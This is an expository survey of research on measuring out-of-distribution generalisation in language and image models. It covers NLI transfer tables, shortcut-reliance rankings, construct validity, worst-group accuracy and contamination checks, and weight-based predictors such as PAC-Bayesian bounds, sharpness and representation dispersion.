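*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi et al., 2025) fine-tuned two families of open-weight models, OPT and OLMo2, to judge whether one sentence implies another. In the main experiments, each model trained on 128 sentence pairs from either MNLI or SNLI, which is based on image captions. The researchers removed pairs labeled "neutral" because datasets apply that label differently, which left a yes-or-no question on which random guessing scores 50%.

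They then tested each model on its own training dataset's test set and on seven others. Three of the seven are adversarial, meaning that their creators looked for examples that would defeat existing models. HANS and PAWS, which Štefánik chose for his proposal, both penalise reliance on shared words. For ANLI, people wrote new examples over several rounds to fool the models of the time. The others are more conventional: SciTail comes from science exams, WNLI tests what a pronoun refers to, and RTE is a general test of inference. These are the average accuracies over three runs for the largest model in each family after fine-tuning on SNLI:

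| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT 30B does no better than chance on PAWS, though a developer who tested it only on MNLI would conclude that it had learned the task. The choice between OPT and OLMo2 also depends on the test, since OPT leads by 16 points on SciTail but trails by 20 on PAWS.

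#### Partial correlation

Two test scores can rise together during training simply because the model is getting better at the task. Boglioni and colleagues therefore used partial correlation, a measure of whether two scores still move together after one has removed the effect of a third, in this case in-distribution accuracy. The calculation has four steps:

1. Save the model at several points during fine-tuning, called checkpoints, and measure its accuracy on the in-distribution test and on two unfamiliar tests, A and B.
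2. Fit a curve that predicts accuracy on A from in-distribution accuracy, and another that does the same for B.
3. Subtract each prediction from the actual score. The remainder, or residual, is how much better or worse the model does than its in-distribution accuracy would suggest.
4. Calculate the ordinary correlation between the residuals for A and those for B.

Here is an invented example that uses straight lines for the predictions:

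| In-distribution | A actual | A predicted | A residual | B actual | B predicted | B residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52 | 50 | +2 | 47 | 50 | −3 |
| 60 | 54 | 55 | −1 | 57 | 54 | +3 |
| 70 | 58 | 60 | −2 | 60 | 58 | +2 |
| 80 | 64 | 65 | −1 | 61 | 62 | −1 |
| 90 | 72 | 70 | +2 | 65 | 66 | −1 |

Both scores rise at every checkpoint, and their ordinary correlation is 0.84. To get the partial correlation, multiply the two residuals in each row and add the products, which gives −6 − 3 − 4 + 1 − 2 = −14. The squared residuals sum to 14 for A and 24 for B, so:

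*partial correlation = −14 / √(14 × 24) ≈ −0.76*

Checkpoints that do unexpectedly well on A tend to do unexpectedly badly on B, although the raw scores suggested the opposite.

In the real data, Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent pattern. The same two test sets could have a positive partial correlation in one model and a negative one in another. The correlations did not strengthen with model size, and training on SNLI rather than MNLI made little difference. The researchers conclude that a fair evaluation needs several unfamiliar test sets.

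The accuracy table supports that conclusion better than the correlations do. With 128 training examples, OPT models of every size stay close to 50% on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS, so their residuals on those tests must be mostly noise, and correlations between noisy numbers will be erratic. Neighbouring checkpoints also resemble each other, so a run contains less independent evidence than the number of checkpoints suggests. Computing a separate partial correlation for each of many more runs would show whether a negative value for a given pair of tests recurs. Boglioni and colleagues would also like to see the analysis extended to larger models and other model families.

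### Test scores compared with shortcut reliance

Several tests can give similar results and still miss a weakness. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared test scores with a direct measure of shortcut use. The study covered ten models for extractive question answering, in which a model picks out the answer to a question from a passage. All ten were trained on SQuAD, the usual dataset for this task. Some were among the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, and the researchers trained others themselves.

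Earlier work had identified five shortcuts that such models use. A model may choose text that is close to words from the question, text that shares words with it, or text that repeats its rarer keywords. It may also prefer answers of a certain length, or pick the first name of the right type, such as the first person mentioned when the question begins with "Who". For each shortcut, the researchers divided SQuAD's validation questions into those that the shortcut can solve and those that it can't. Shortcut reliance is the relative fall in accuracy between the two groups:

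*shortcut reliance = (accuracy where the shortcut works − accuracy where it fails) / accuracy where it works*

A model with 90% accuracy on the first group and 81% on the second has a reliance of 10%. Average reliance across the five shortcuts ranged from 3.6% for ELECTRA-Large to 7.2% for the older BERT-Base. Answer length caused the largest drops, between 10% and 17%.

The measure assumes that the two groups of questions would be equally hard without the shortcut, which is doubtful because an answer that is unusually long or far from the question's words may also be harder for a careful human reader. Comparing models on the same questions removes part of the problem, but a weak model may lose more accuracy on hard questions than a strong one, which would look like greater reliance on the shortcut. Human scores on both groups would help estimate the size of this effect.

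Štefánik and colleagues ranked the ten models by shortcut reliance and by each test score, then compared the rankings with Kendall's *τ*. This statistic counts how many pairs of models appear in the same order in both rankings:

*τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs*

Identical rankings give 1, and equal numbers of agreements and disagreements give 0. Ten models form 45 pairs. The last column of the table below comes from a separate experiment, in which the researchers trained one model, RoBERTa-Large, on each dataset and measured its average reliance on SQuAD's shortcuts.

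| Dataset | *τ* with shortcut ranking | Pairs in the same order (approx.) | Reliance after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 41 of 45 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 40 of 45 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 39 of 45 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 | 38 of 45 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 28 of 45 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 25 of 45 | 3.2% |

(The *τ* values come from the study's heat map. Its table of datasets gives 0.87 for TriviaQA and 0.78 for AdversarialQA, which leaves the overall picture the same.)

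A developer who ranked these models by NaturalQuestions score would learn almost nothing about their shortcut use. The ordinary SQuAD test, which has no distribution shift, would be far more informative, but it has an advantage in this comparison because the reliance measure uses the same validation questions. The sample is also only ten models. At that size, unrelated rankings would produce *τ* values with a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the SearchQA and NaturalQuestions results are compatible with no relation, and the order of the top four datasets is uncertain.

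A test with a high *τ* can still rank the wrong model first. NewsQA scores put most pairs of models in the right order, but they place T5-Large first, even though its average reliance is 4.7% and ELECTRA-Large's is 3.6%. The gap is only about one percentage point, so choosing T5-Large would make little difference here.

#### When an unfamiliar dataset shares the shortcut

A test cannot expose a shortcut that also works on the test data. In the earlier word-overlap example, the overlap-only model scores higher than the other model whenever overlap gives the right answer for 90% of the test pairs, even if those pairs come from a new source with new topics. It scores lower only on a dataset where overlap gives the wrong answer more often.

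The training experiment shows that question-answering datasets share shortcuts. Models trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much as the model trained on SQuAD. Even those trained on NewsQA and AdversarialQA relied significantly on several of them. Part of the drop for the TriviaQA and SearchQA models may instead occur because they weren't trained on SQuAD and have extra trouble with its harder questions.

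Shared shortcuts cannot fully explain why some tests are uninformative. Models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA rely on shortcuts about equally, but TriviaQA scores rank models well by shortcut use and SearchQA scores do not. Štefánik and colleagues suspect the format is responsible. SearchQA separates sections of a passage with special delimiters, and NaturalQuestions includes references within the text, so scores may partly depend on how well a model handles these marks. Removing the marks and ranking the models again would test this explanation, which is so far based on two datasets.

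Each study covers only one task, and the models are small or old by current standards. None is a reasoning model, so the rankings may not hold for newer models. Still, the counterexamples show that developers cannot choose an unfamiliar dataset just because it is convenient and treat its score as a measure of robustness. Reasoning models also perform unevenly across surface changes, so there is little reason to think that newer models avoid this problem.

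### Matching the test to the question

Evaluations of training methods meant to remove shortcuts have the same problem. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark did poorly on another. They advise practitioners to choose the method that does best on the benchmark most similar to their own problem.

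To apply this advice, a developer needs a way to describe similarity. GenBench, a taxonomy by Hupkes and colleagues, classifies generalisation tests by five features. The right-hand column shows how it classifies the test of OPT on PAWS.

| Feature | Main options | OPT fine-tuned on SNLI, tested on PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Practical use; comparison with human learning; whether the model solves the task as intended; fairness | Whether it solves the task as intended |
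| Type of generalisation | New combinations of known parts, grammatical structures, tasks, languages or domains; robustness to misleading patterns | Robustness to misleading patterns |
| Type of shift | Inputs; right answers; both; assumed without checking | Inputs |
| Source of shift | Natural differences; deliberate splits of natural data; one generated dataset; only generated data | One generated dataset |
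| Place of shift | Between any two of pretraining, fine-tuning and testing, or several at once | Between fine-tuning and testing |

Using several test sets prevents a developer from mistaking one good result for general robustness. Classifying the tests first prevents the developer from choosing five that all vary the same thing. It can also show that a test doesn't suit its purpose. Hupkes and colleagues found that more than 20% of studies with a practical motivation used artificially split or entirely generated data, which may not predict performance in real use. They knew of very few studies that compare results on generated and natural shifts, and call for more.

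Even with a clearly described shift, a benchmark may not measure the ability in its title. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what it claims to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly treat benchmark results as capabilities, so a model that does well on mathematics problems is said to reason mathematically. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, use AIME, the school competition that also supplied the problems for the scrambling tests, to show how this inference can fail. AIME does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A good score therefore does not show that a model can solve similar problems with larger numbers.

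Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Just over half of the benchmark papers (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and at least 27% selected some of their items because the data was readily available. Two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so these percentages are approximate. Bean and colleagues recommend that researchers define the ability they want to measure, sample items that represent it, and test incidental demands separately. For example, if a reasoning test requires a strict output format, testing the format separately would keep formatting errors from being mistaken for reasoning failures.

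### Failures that an average conceals

A model can have a high mean score and still fail on one kind of example. Worst-group accuracy is designed to expose this. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) defines a group as a combination of a label and an attribute that does not causally affect it, and worst-group accuracy as the lowest accuracy in any group. The overlap-only model from the earlier example averages 90% on pairs like its training data but scores 0% on two groups: high-overlap pairs whose right answer is "no" and low-overlap pairs whose right answer is "yes".

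According to *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), evaluators usually report worst-group accuracy for image datasets with deliberately underrepresented groups, and average accuracy for those with balanced domains. Reporting both prevents a gain on common examples from hiding a loss on rare ones. Worst-group accuracy treats every group as equally important, so a developer may also want to weight errors by the harm they cause.

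#### Yes-bias and the answer key

The same idea can expose a model that favours one answer. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tests whether 29 models can tell which conclusions about probability follow from short statements. For example, if Savir must be at the party, then he will probably be there. The paper defines a model's "competence floor" as the lower of its accuracies on questions whose right answer is "yes" and questions whose right answer is "no". The smallest Qwen3 model scores 54.8% overall by nearly always answering "yes", and its floor is below 10%. Only nine models have a floor above 50%. A floor would also help to interpret OPT's result on PAWS. If half of the right answers were "yes", a model would score 50% either by guessing or by answering "yes" to every pair because the words match.

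For the strongest models, however, the floor seems to reflect a problem with the answer key. Showing that an inference is invalid doesn't show that its conclusion is false. If Savir *might* be at the party, it doesn't follow that he probably will be, but that isn't ruled out either. Yet the key lists "yes" as the correct answer to "Is it false that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 matches the key on only 25% of the negated questions about invalid inferences, which lowers its floor to 57%. On questions without negation, the lower of its two accuracies is 87%.

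Results from Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, support the same conclusion. Its accuracy rounds to 100% when asked whether a conclusion is valid or invalid to draw, but is 85% when asked whether the conclusion is true or false. The bias of weaker models looks more genuine, because only ten of the 29 exceed 50% even without the negated questions. Hasan and colleagues turned extended reasoning off, or to its lowest setting, wherever they could, so the results apply to quick answers.

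#### Small and unknown groups

Rare groups are often too small to measure reliably. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares methods for correcting shortcut use. In all but one of its datasets, the minority groups had only two validation examples. Validation scores were much higher than test scores and sometimes led to the wrong choice of training settings. A model can easily score well on two examples by chance. If it is right half the time, it has a one in four chance of getting both right. If a developer tries 20 such models and their results are independent, the chance that at least one looks perfect is over 99%. Larger groups, confidence intervals and a final test on data not used for model selection reduce this risk.

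Measuring worst-group accuracy also requires knowing which groups to check. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searches for groups that nobody had labelled. Across many models, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy tend to rise together, a pattern called accuracy-on-the-line. Salaudeen and colleagues found that this pattern can result from pooling very different examples, though researchers often take it as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare. Their method, OODSelect, identifies coherent subsets of the shifted data in which the pattern does not hold.

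Suppose model X scores 85% in-distribution and model Y scores 90%. On four fifths of the shifted examples, X scores 75% and Y scores 82%, but on the remaining fifth X scores 60% and Y only 45%. Over all the shifted examples, X scores 72% and Y about 75%, so Y still seems more robust, and the pooled scores don't show that it is 15 points worse than X on one example in five.

Some examples are hard for every model even though they involve no shortcut. MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* explains that the researchers separated out the examples models most often got wrong, to avoid confusing difficulty with shortcuts. A search over many subsets will also find some reversals by chance. A reversal becomes convincing when it recurs in models the search did not use.

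### Separating robustness from luck and memory

A single fine-tuning run can give a badly misleading score. When Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo2 32B on MNLI, its average accuracy on SNLI was 81.8%, with a spread of about 25 points either way across three runs. Repeating the training keeps researchers from mistaking one lucky or unlucky run for a property of the method. For a finished model, the equivalent is to sample several answers to each question. Having the model always choose the most probable word makes its answers more repeatable, but the test then covers only one of the answers a user might receive.

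For paired comparisons such as perturbation tests, McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain a drop. It uses only the questions whose result changed. If the change of wording made no difference, each of these answers would be equally likely to be lost or gained. In the earlier example with 12 answers lost and 4 gained, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time. With 8 lost and none gained, the probability would be below 1%.

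Testing on more datasets raises the chance of a false alarm. With seven independent tests and a 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 30%, so the threshold should be stricter. Yet only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

A model can also do well because the test items were in its pretraining data. Boglioni and colleagues tried two checks for this contamination. Min-K%++ measures the probability a model assigns to the least expected words of a text, which tends to be high if the model has memorised the text. Time Travel in LLMs gives a model the beginning of a test item and compares its continuation with the real one. Most of the results were inconclusive. OLMo2's training data is public, but searching such a large collection directly was harder than the researchers had expected.

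Boglioni and colleagues consider outright memorisation of the test data unlikely, and OPT's chance-level score on PAWS supports this view. Partial exposure could still have raised some scores. OLMo2 is two years newer than OPT, and its 20-point lead on PAWS could come from better pretraining or from more exposure to the test data. Test data can also leak if developers use test results to choose among checkpoints. Boglioni and colleagues avoided this by choosing the checkpoint with the highest in-distribution accuracy.

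Freshly generated items, like those in GSM-Symbolic for school mathematics, protect better against memorisation. Hasan and colleagues used a program to produce 14,320 prompts from fifteen templates, varying the names, activities and ways of asking the question. A developer can generate a new set for each model and keep it private. But the number of prompts overstates the amount of evidence, because models tend to pass or fail items from the same template together, so the statistical analysis should treat those items as a cluster. A mistake in a template also recurs in every item built from it, as happened with the questions about Savir. Having people answer a sample from each template before any model does would catch many such mistakes. Testing on recent, naturally written examples of the same problem would then show whether a weakness found with templates also occurs in ordinary use.

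## Estimating generalisation from a model's weights

Developers compute the oldest generalisation estimates from a model's trained weights and its training data. These estimates need no data from the shifted distribution, whereas perturbation tests and unfamiliar test sets need labelled examples from it. In small image classifiers, the best of these estimates predict moderately well how much accuracy a network loses between its training images and new images from the same source. There is much less evidence that they predict accuracy after a distribution shift, and there is some evidence against it.

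### Size and norms of the weights

Classical learning theory predicts that a model with more adjustable numbers will generalise worse, because it can fit accidental patterns in its training data as well as real ones. For example, a polynomial with enough terms can pass through any set of points and still be badly wrong between them. The simplest measure of a model's capacity to fit data is its number of weights. The VC dimension, a more refined measure, is the size of the largest set of examples that a type of model can label in every possible way. Both measures predict generalisation poorly for modern networks, where extra weights often improve accuracy on new data.

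Norms measure how large the weights are. The parameter norm is the square root of the sum of all squared weights. Other measures use the distance between the trained weights and their random starting values, or the product of the layers' spectral norms. A layer's spectral norm is the most it can stretch an input. The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each route from input to output and adds up the products. All these measures are based on the idea that small weights keep a network's output from changing abruptly between similar inputs.

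A norm can change while the network's decisions stay the same. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a linear classifier, which chooses a label by the sign of a weighted sum. Multiplying all its weights by ten leaves the signs and the error unchanged, but makes a bound proportional to the norm ten times larger. In the paper's account, the data and the training algorithm together produce the norm of a trained classifier, so the norm can predict error without causing it.

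### PAC-Bayesian bounds

A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee that error on new data will not exceed a certain value. PAC-Bayesian bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") apply to a cloud of similar networks. Before seeing the training data, the developer chooses a probability distribution *P* over possible weights. After training, the developer chooses a second distribution *Q*, usually the trained weights plus random noise. With probability at least 1 − *δ* over the choice of *n* training examples, a standard form of the bound is:

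*error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n / δ)) / 2n)*

Both errors are averages over networks sampled from *Q*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(*Q*‖*P*), measures how much *Q* differs from *P* and is zero if the two are identical.

With *n* = 60,000 and *δ* = 0.05, the logarithm is about 9, which hardly affects the result. A divergence of 5,000 adds √(5,009 / 120,000) ≈ 0.20, so networks with 2% error on the training data have at most about 22% error on new data. A divergence of 500,000 adds about 2.04. Error rates cannot exceed 1, so this bound provides no information, and researchers call it vacuous.

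A simple choice of distributions shows how a network might reach either number. Suppose that both are normal distributions with the same standard deviation *σ* for every weight, and that *P* is centred on the starting weights and *Q* on the trained ones. Then:

*KL(Q‖P) = (distance between starting and trained weights)² / 2σ²*

If a network's weights have moved a distance of 10 and it still works with noise of *σ* = 0.1 on each weight, the divergence is 5,000. If it tolerates noise of only 0.01, the divergence is 500,000. The bound is therefore tight only if the weights have not moved far and tolerate noise.

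Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, consider almost all existing generalisation bounds vacuous for current deep networks. They cite Dziugaite and Roy (2017) as an exception, who obtained a non-vacuous bound by directly optimising *Q*, the posterior distribution over the network's weights.

Applying the bound to language models raises two further problems. First, the bound requires training and new examples to come from the same distribution, so even a tight bound guarantees nothing after a shift. Second, *P* must not depend on the training examples. For a fine-tuned model, the natural choice is to centre *P* on the pretrained weights, because fine-tuning usually changes them only a little. This is valid only if the fine-tuning examples were absent from the pretraining data, which outsiders can seldom check.

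### Sharpness

Sharpness is the largest increase in the training loss *L* that any change *ε* to the weights *w* can cause, if the change has a length of at most *ρ*:

*sharpness = max L(w + ε) − L(w), over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ*

Consider a network with two weights, *u* and *v*, and the loss *L* = ½(100*u*² + *v*²), which is lowest when both are zero. Moving a distance *ρ* = 0.1 from the minimum raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5 along *u* and by 0.005 along *v*. The sharpness is the largest increase within that distance, 0.5. For any loss of this quadratic form, sharpness at the minimum is ½*λρ*², where *λ* is the curvature in the steepest direction, or the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss). Some versions of the measure add random noise to the weights instead of moving them in the worst direction, and report the average increase in loss.

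The usual argument for flat minima assumes that new data moves the loss surface only slightly, so a network in a wide valley still has a low loss, while one in a narrow valley may have a high one. This is plausible for a fresh sample from the same source, but less so for a shift that reverses a shortcut. A network that relies on word overlap may be far from a minimum on sentence pairs where overlap gives the wrong answer, however wide its valley was in training.

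### Two large correlation studies

Jiang and colleagues trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They varied seven settings with three values each: batch size, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network in training), learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and the optimisation algorithm. With repetitions and a second dataset of house numbers from street photographs, they trained more than 10,000 networks in total. They stopped training each network when its loss reached 0.01, because otherwise the training loss would have predicted which networks generalise.

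Jiang and colleagues computed more than 40 measures and compared each with the generalisation gap, which is test error minus training error. One statistic they used for this comparison was Kendall's *τ* over all pairs of networks. Its weakness is that a measure can score well by tracking a single setting. They calculate that a measure which ranked networks perfectly by depth and otherwise guessed would have a *τ* of 0.36.

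They therefore added a second statistic, *Ψ*. To calculate it, they group networks that differ in only one setting, compute *τ* within each group, and average the results first for each setting and then across all seven. The depth-only measure has a *Ψ* of 0.11. A positive value in the table means that networks that score higher on the measure tend to have a larger gap, as theory predicts.

| Measure | *τ*, all pairs | *Ψ* | Lowest average for one setting |
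|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness relative to each weight's size | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.15 (dropout) |
| Bound from worst-case sharpness | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.36 (dropout) |
| PAC-Bayesian bound with random noise | 0.29 | 0.36 | −0.09 (width) |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.05 (learning rate) |
| Variance of gradients at the end of training | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.12 (dropout) |
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.91 (depth) |
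| Distance from starting weights | −0.26 | −0.34 | −0.83 (dropout) |
| Bound from spectral norms | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.91 (depth) |

The best measure finds the largest change to the weights, relative to each weight's size, that keeps training error at or below 10%. A smaller change means a sharper network. The measure's *τ* of 0.48 means it orders about 74% of pairs of networks correctly, which is useful for research but weak as a basis for choosing between two particular networks. For comparison, ranking the networks by their true generalisation gap plus random noise of 2 percentage points gives a *τ* of 0.71 and a *Ψ* of 0.49.

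On the first statistic, the spectral bound has the strongest relation to the generalisation gap, but in the opposite direction from the theory. Reversing its ranking would give a seemingly excellent predictor, though Jiang and colleagues trace most of its predictive power to depth, which is already known from the network's design.

Dziugaite and colleagues objected to the averaging because, they argued, a theory of generalisation should hold in every setting it is meant to cover, and a good average can hide complete failure in some of them. They trained ten networks in each of 1,000 configurations, varying learning rate, depth, width, dataset and the number of training examples. After discarding 300 runs that failed to reach the required training loss and accuracy, they tested 24 measures on pairs of configurations that differ in one respect. For each pair they computed the sign-error, which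 is the share of comparisons in which a measure wrongly predicts whether the generalisation gap rises or falls, with more weight on comparisons where the gaps differ clearly.

Each of the 24 measures had a sign-error of 100% for at least one pair of configurations. One of the better measures, a PAC-Bayesian version of sharpness, did well when depth rose from three blocks of layers to four but failed completely when it rose from four to five. Most measures did well when the number of training examples changed. Width was harder to assess because it barely affected generalisation. Only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons remained after Dziugaite and colleagues removed differences too small to distinguish from noise.

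The worst case is a severe criterion because one odd pair among thousands decides it, and the 100 comparisons for each pair come from only twenty trained networks. Still, it shows that a good average in the earlier study doesn't guarantee that a measure will work in a new configuration. The average results of the two studies are largely similar, with path norms and sharpness-based measures doing well in both and spectral measures doing poorly.

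#### The gap they measured

The study by Jiang and colleagues used test images from the same distribution as its training images, and measured correlation with Kendall's *τ*. Štefánik's proposal, however, describes it as a comparison with out-of-distribution performance, and concludes from it that no label-free measure reaches an average Spearman correlation above 0.5. Dziugaite and colleagues also tested on images from the training distribution, and by "distributional robustness" they mean that predictions hold across training configurations.

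The error on shifted data has three parts:

*error on shifted data = training error + (test error − training error) + (error on shifted data − test error)*

Both studies tried to predict the second part, the train–test gap. The third part is the robustness gap. The overlap-only model from the earlier example has a train–test gap of zero, but a robustness gap of 40 points on data where overlap is uninformative. A perfect predictor of the train–test gap would still give this model the best possible score.

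The rankings of measures therefore give no direct evidence about Štefánik's first question. They might give some indirect evidence, because in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy often rise together across models. But a developer can use that pattern without computing sharpness, by measuring in-distribution accuracy on a few hundred held-out examples from the original source. A measure is worth computing only if it helps predict how a model will do on shifted data beyond what its in-distribution accuracy already suggests.

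### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that the ordinary definition of sharpness is flawed even within one distribution. Many networks use rectified units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying the weights that enter such a unit by 10 and dividing those that leave it by 10 doesn't change the network's output for any input, but it does change how sensitive the network is to a fixed change in its weights.

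The smallest example has one weight, *a*, before the unit and one weight, *b*, after it. For input 1 and target 1, the squared error is (*ab* − 1)², and every pair of positive weights with *ab* = 1 gives the same function.

| Weights | Output for input 1 | Steepest curvature | Sharpness, *ρ* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1, *b* = 1 | 1 | 4 | about 0.02 |
| *a* = 10, *b* = 0.1 | 1 | about 200 | about 1 |

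The second network is about fifty times as sharp as the first and makes exactly the same predictions. Dinh and colleagues prove that an equivalent network can be made arbitrarily sharp, provided the original minimum has some curvature. It cannot always be made flatter, and in this example the curvature never falls below 4. Flatness can also be defined as the volume of the region around a minimum where the loss stays nearly constant, but for these networks that volume is infinite at every minimum, so all of them count as equally flat.

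This rules out ordinary sharpness as a cause of good generalisation in itself. Sharpness could still correlate with generalisation among the networks people train, because training may never produce such lopsided weights. Jiang and colleagues found such a correlation two years later, after merging their networks' normalisation layers into the neighbouring weights to limit the problem.

#### Measures that ignore rescaling

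Adaptive sharpness limits the change in each weight to a fraction of that weight's size. If both weights in the example may change by up to 10%, their product can rise to 1.21, and the largest loss is 0.21² ≈ 0.044 for either network. A classifier that already gets every training example right can still lower its loss and adaptive sharpness by scaling up its outputs, which makes it more confident without changing any answer. Researchers can remove this effect by bringing the outputs to a common scale before measuring sharpness.

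Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, propose a different remedy. They argue that what matters is how unevenly curvature is spread over directions. They take the eigenvalues *λᵢ* of the Hessian for one layer, divide each by their total to get shares *pᵢ*, and compute:

*Rényi sharpness = −(1 / (1 − α)) · ln Σ pᵢ^α*

*α* sets how much weight the largest shares receive. With *α* = 2 and four directions of equal curvature, each share is ¼ and the result is ln(¼) ≈ −1.39. If the curvatures are 97, 1, 1 and 1, the result is about −0.06, which counts as sharper. Rescaling a layer multiplies all its curvatures by the same factor, so the shares do not change.

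However, the measure also ignores real differences in overall steepness. Four curvatures of 100 give the same −1.39 as four curvatures of 1, even though the same change in the weights raises the loss a hundred times as much when the curvatures are 100.

Zhang and colleagues report strong and consistent correlations between Rényi sharpness and generalisation, and also prove two bounds that contain the measure. The bounds add little support, so the case for Rényi sharpness depends on the experiments. In one bound, for a layer with a million weights and 60,000 training examples, varying the measure across its whole possible range changes the guarantee by less than 0.01. Like the older bounds, these concern new data from the same distribution as the training data.

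### Sharpness in transformers

Removing the rescaling problem did not restore the correlation between sharpness and generalisation. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) measured adaptive sharpness in several modern settings, mostly using transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained some networks from scratch on images and fine-tuned others, including BERT, an early language model that they tuned on sentence pairs from MNLI. They compared only networks with the same architecture and training set, which should have made a correlation easier to find.

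Overall, sharpness did not correlate strongly with generalisation. For 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet photographs, the correlation between sharpness and error was close to zero or negative, both on ordinary test images and on shifted versions. In several settings, sharper networks consistently had lower out-of-distribution error, contrary to the valley argument.

Sharpness did correlate with some training settings, above all the learning rate, which can help or hurt generalisation depending on the setup. This confounding threatens Štefánik's step from finding a correlated measure to using it as a training objective. It may also explain why older studies found a positive correlation, if a higher learning rate produced networks that were flatter and also generalised better. A developer cannot simply reverse the ranking either, because the direction of the correlation changes between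 setups.

*Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) shows that whether the flattest networks generalise well depends on the architecture and the data. For some two-layer networks, flatness provably implies generalisation, but for others, some of the flattest solutions do not generalise at all. In some of these latter cases, training to minimise sharpness still finds a solution that generalises, so it can succeed for reasons other than flatness.

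#### Low-rank fine-tuning

Developers often adapt large language models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights *W* and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices, *BA*. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-8 correction means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Anyone measuring sharpness must then choose which weights to perturb. Sharpness computed on the two factors also has the rescaling problem, because doubling *B* and halving *A* changes the sharpness but not the correction.

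*EFlat-LoRA* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines sharpness on the combined matrix *W* + *BA*, then translates the worst change into an equivalent change to *B* alone. This solves the problem within each correction, but not between the layers of the network. Using this definition for sharpness-aware training, Deng, Zhu and colleagues report that a RoBERTa-large model scored 1.0% higher on average on the GLUE tasks than with ordinary LoRA. They conclude that sharpness is closely related to generalisation in LoRA fine-tuning. A small gain from one training method is weak evidence for that, especially given Wen and colleagues' result. A direct test would be to fine-tune many LoRA models in different ways and correlate their sharpness with their accuracy on shifted data.

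### Representation dispersion

*On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent measure for language models, called representation dispersion. A model's final layer computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each text. Representation dispersion is the average distance between these vectors over all pairs of texts, where distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 0 if all the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles on average.

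One study sorted 100,000 passages of 512 tokens into bins by perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. In models from the Llama, Phi, Mistral and Qwen families, the bins with lower perplexity had more widely spread vectors (higher dispersion), and the relation was strongest in the deeper layers. Because this compares texts within one model, it shows which texts that model predicts poorly. It doesn't show whether a model with higher dispersion performs better on unfamiliar text.

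In a second experiment, Li and colleagues separated the multiple-choice questions a model had answered correctly from those it had got wrong, then drew sets of 100 with anything from 0% to 100% correct. Average distance rose steadily with the share of correct answers, and they suggest sorting unlabelled data by dispersion to find likely failures. However, dispersion can only be measured over a set of texts, so a developer must first decide how to group the questions. Topic could also affect the result, since a set that covers many subjects will probably be more spread out than a set on one subject, whatever the model's accuracy. Repeating the experiment within single topics would test this.

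The version that uses weights alone compares the vectors a model stores for individual output tokens. For mathematics, Li and colleagues add the average distance between digits to the average distance between digits and everyday words. Computing this "dispersion gap" takes a few seconds of matrix arithmetic and requires no text. It correctly ranked nine Qwen models by accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems.

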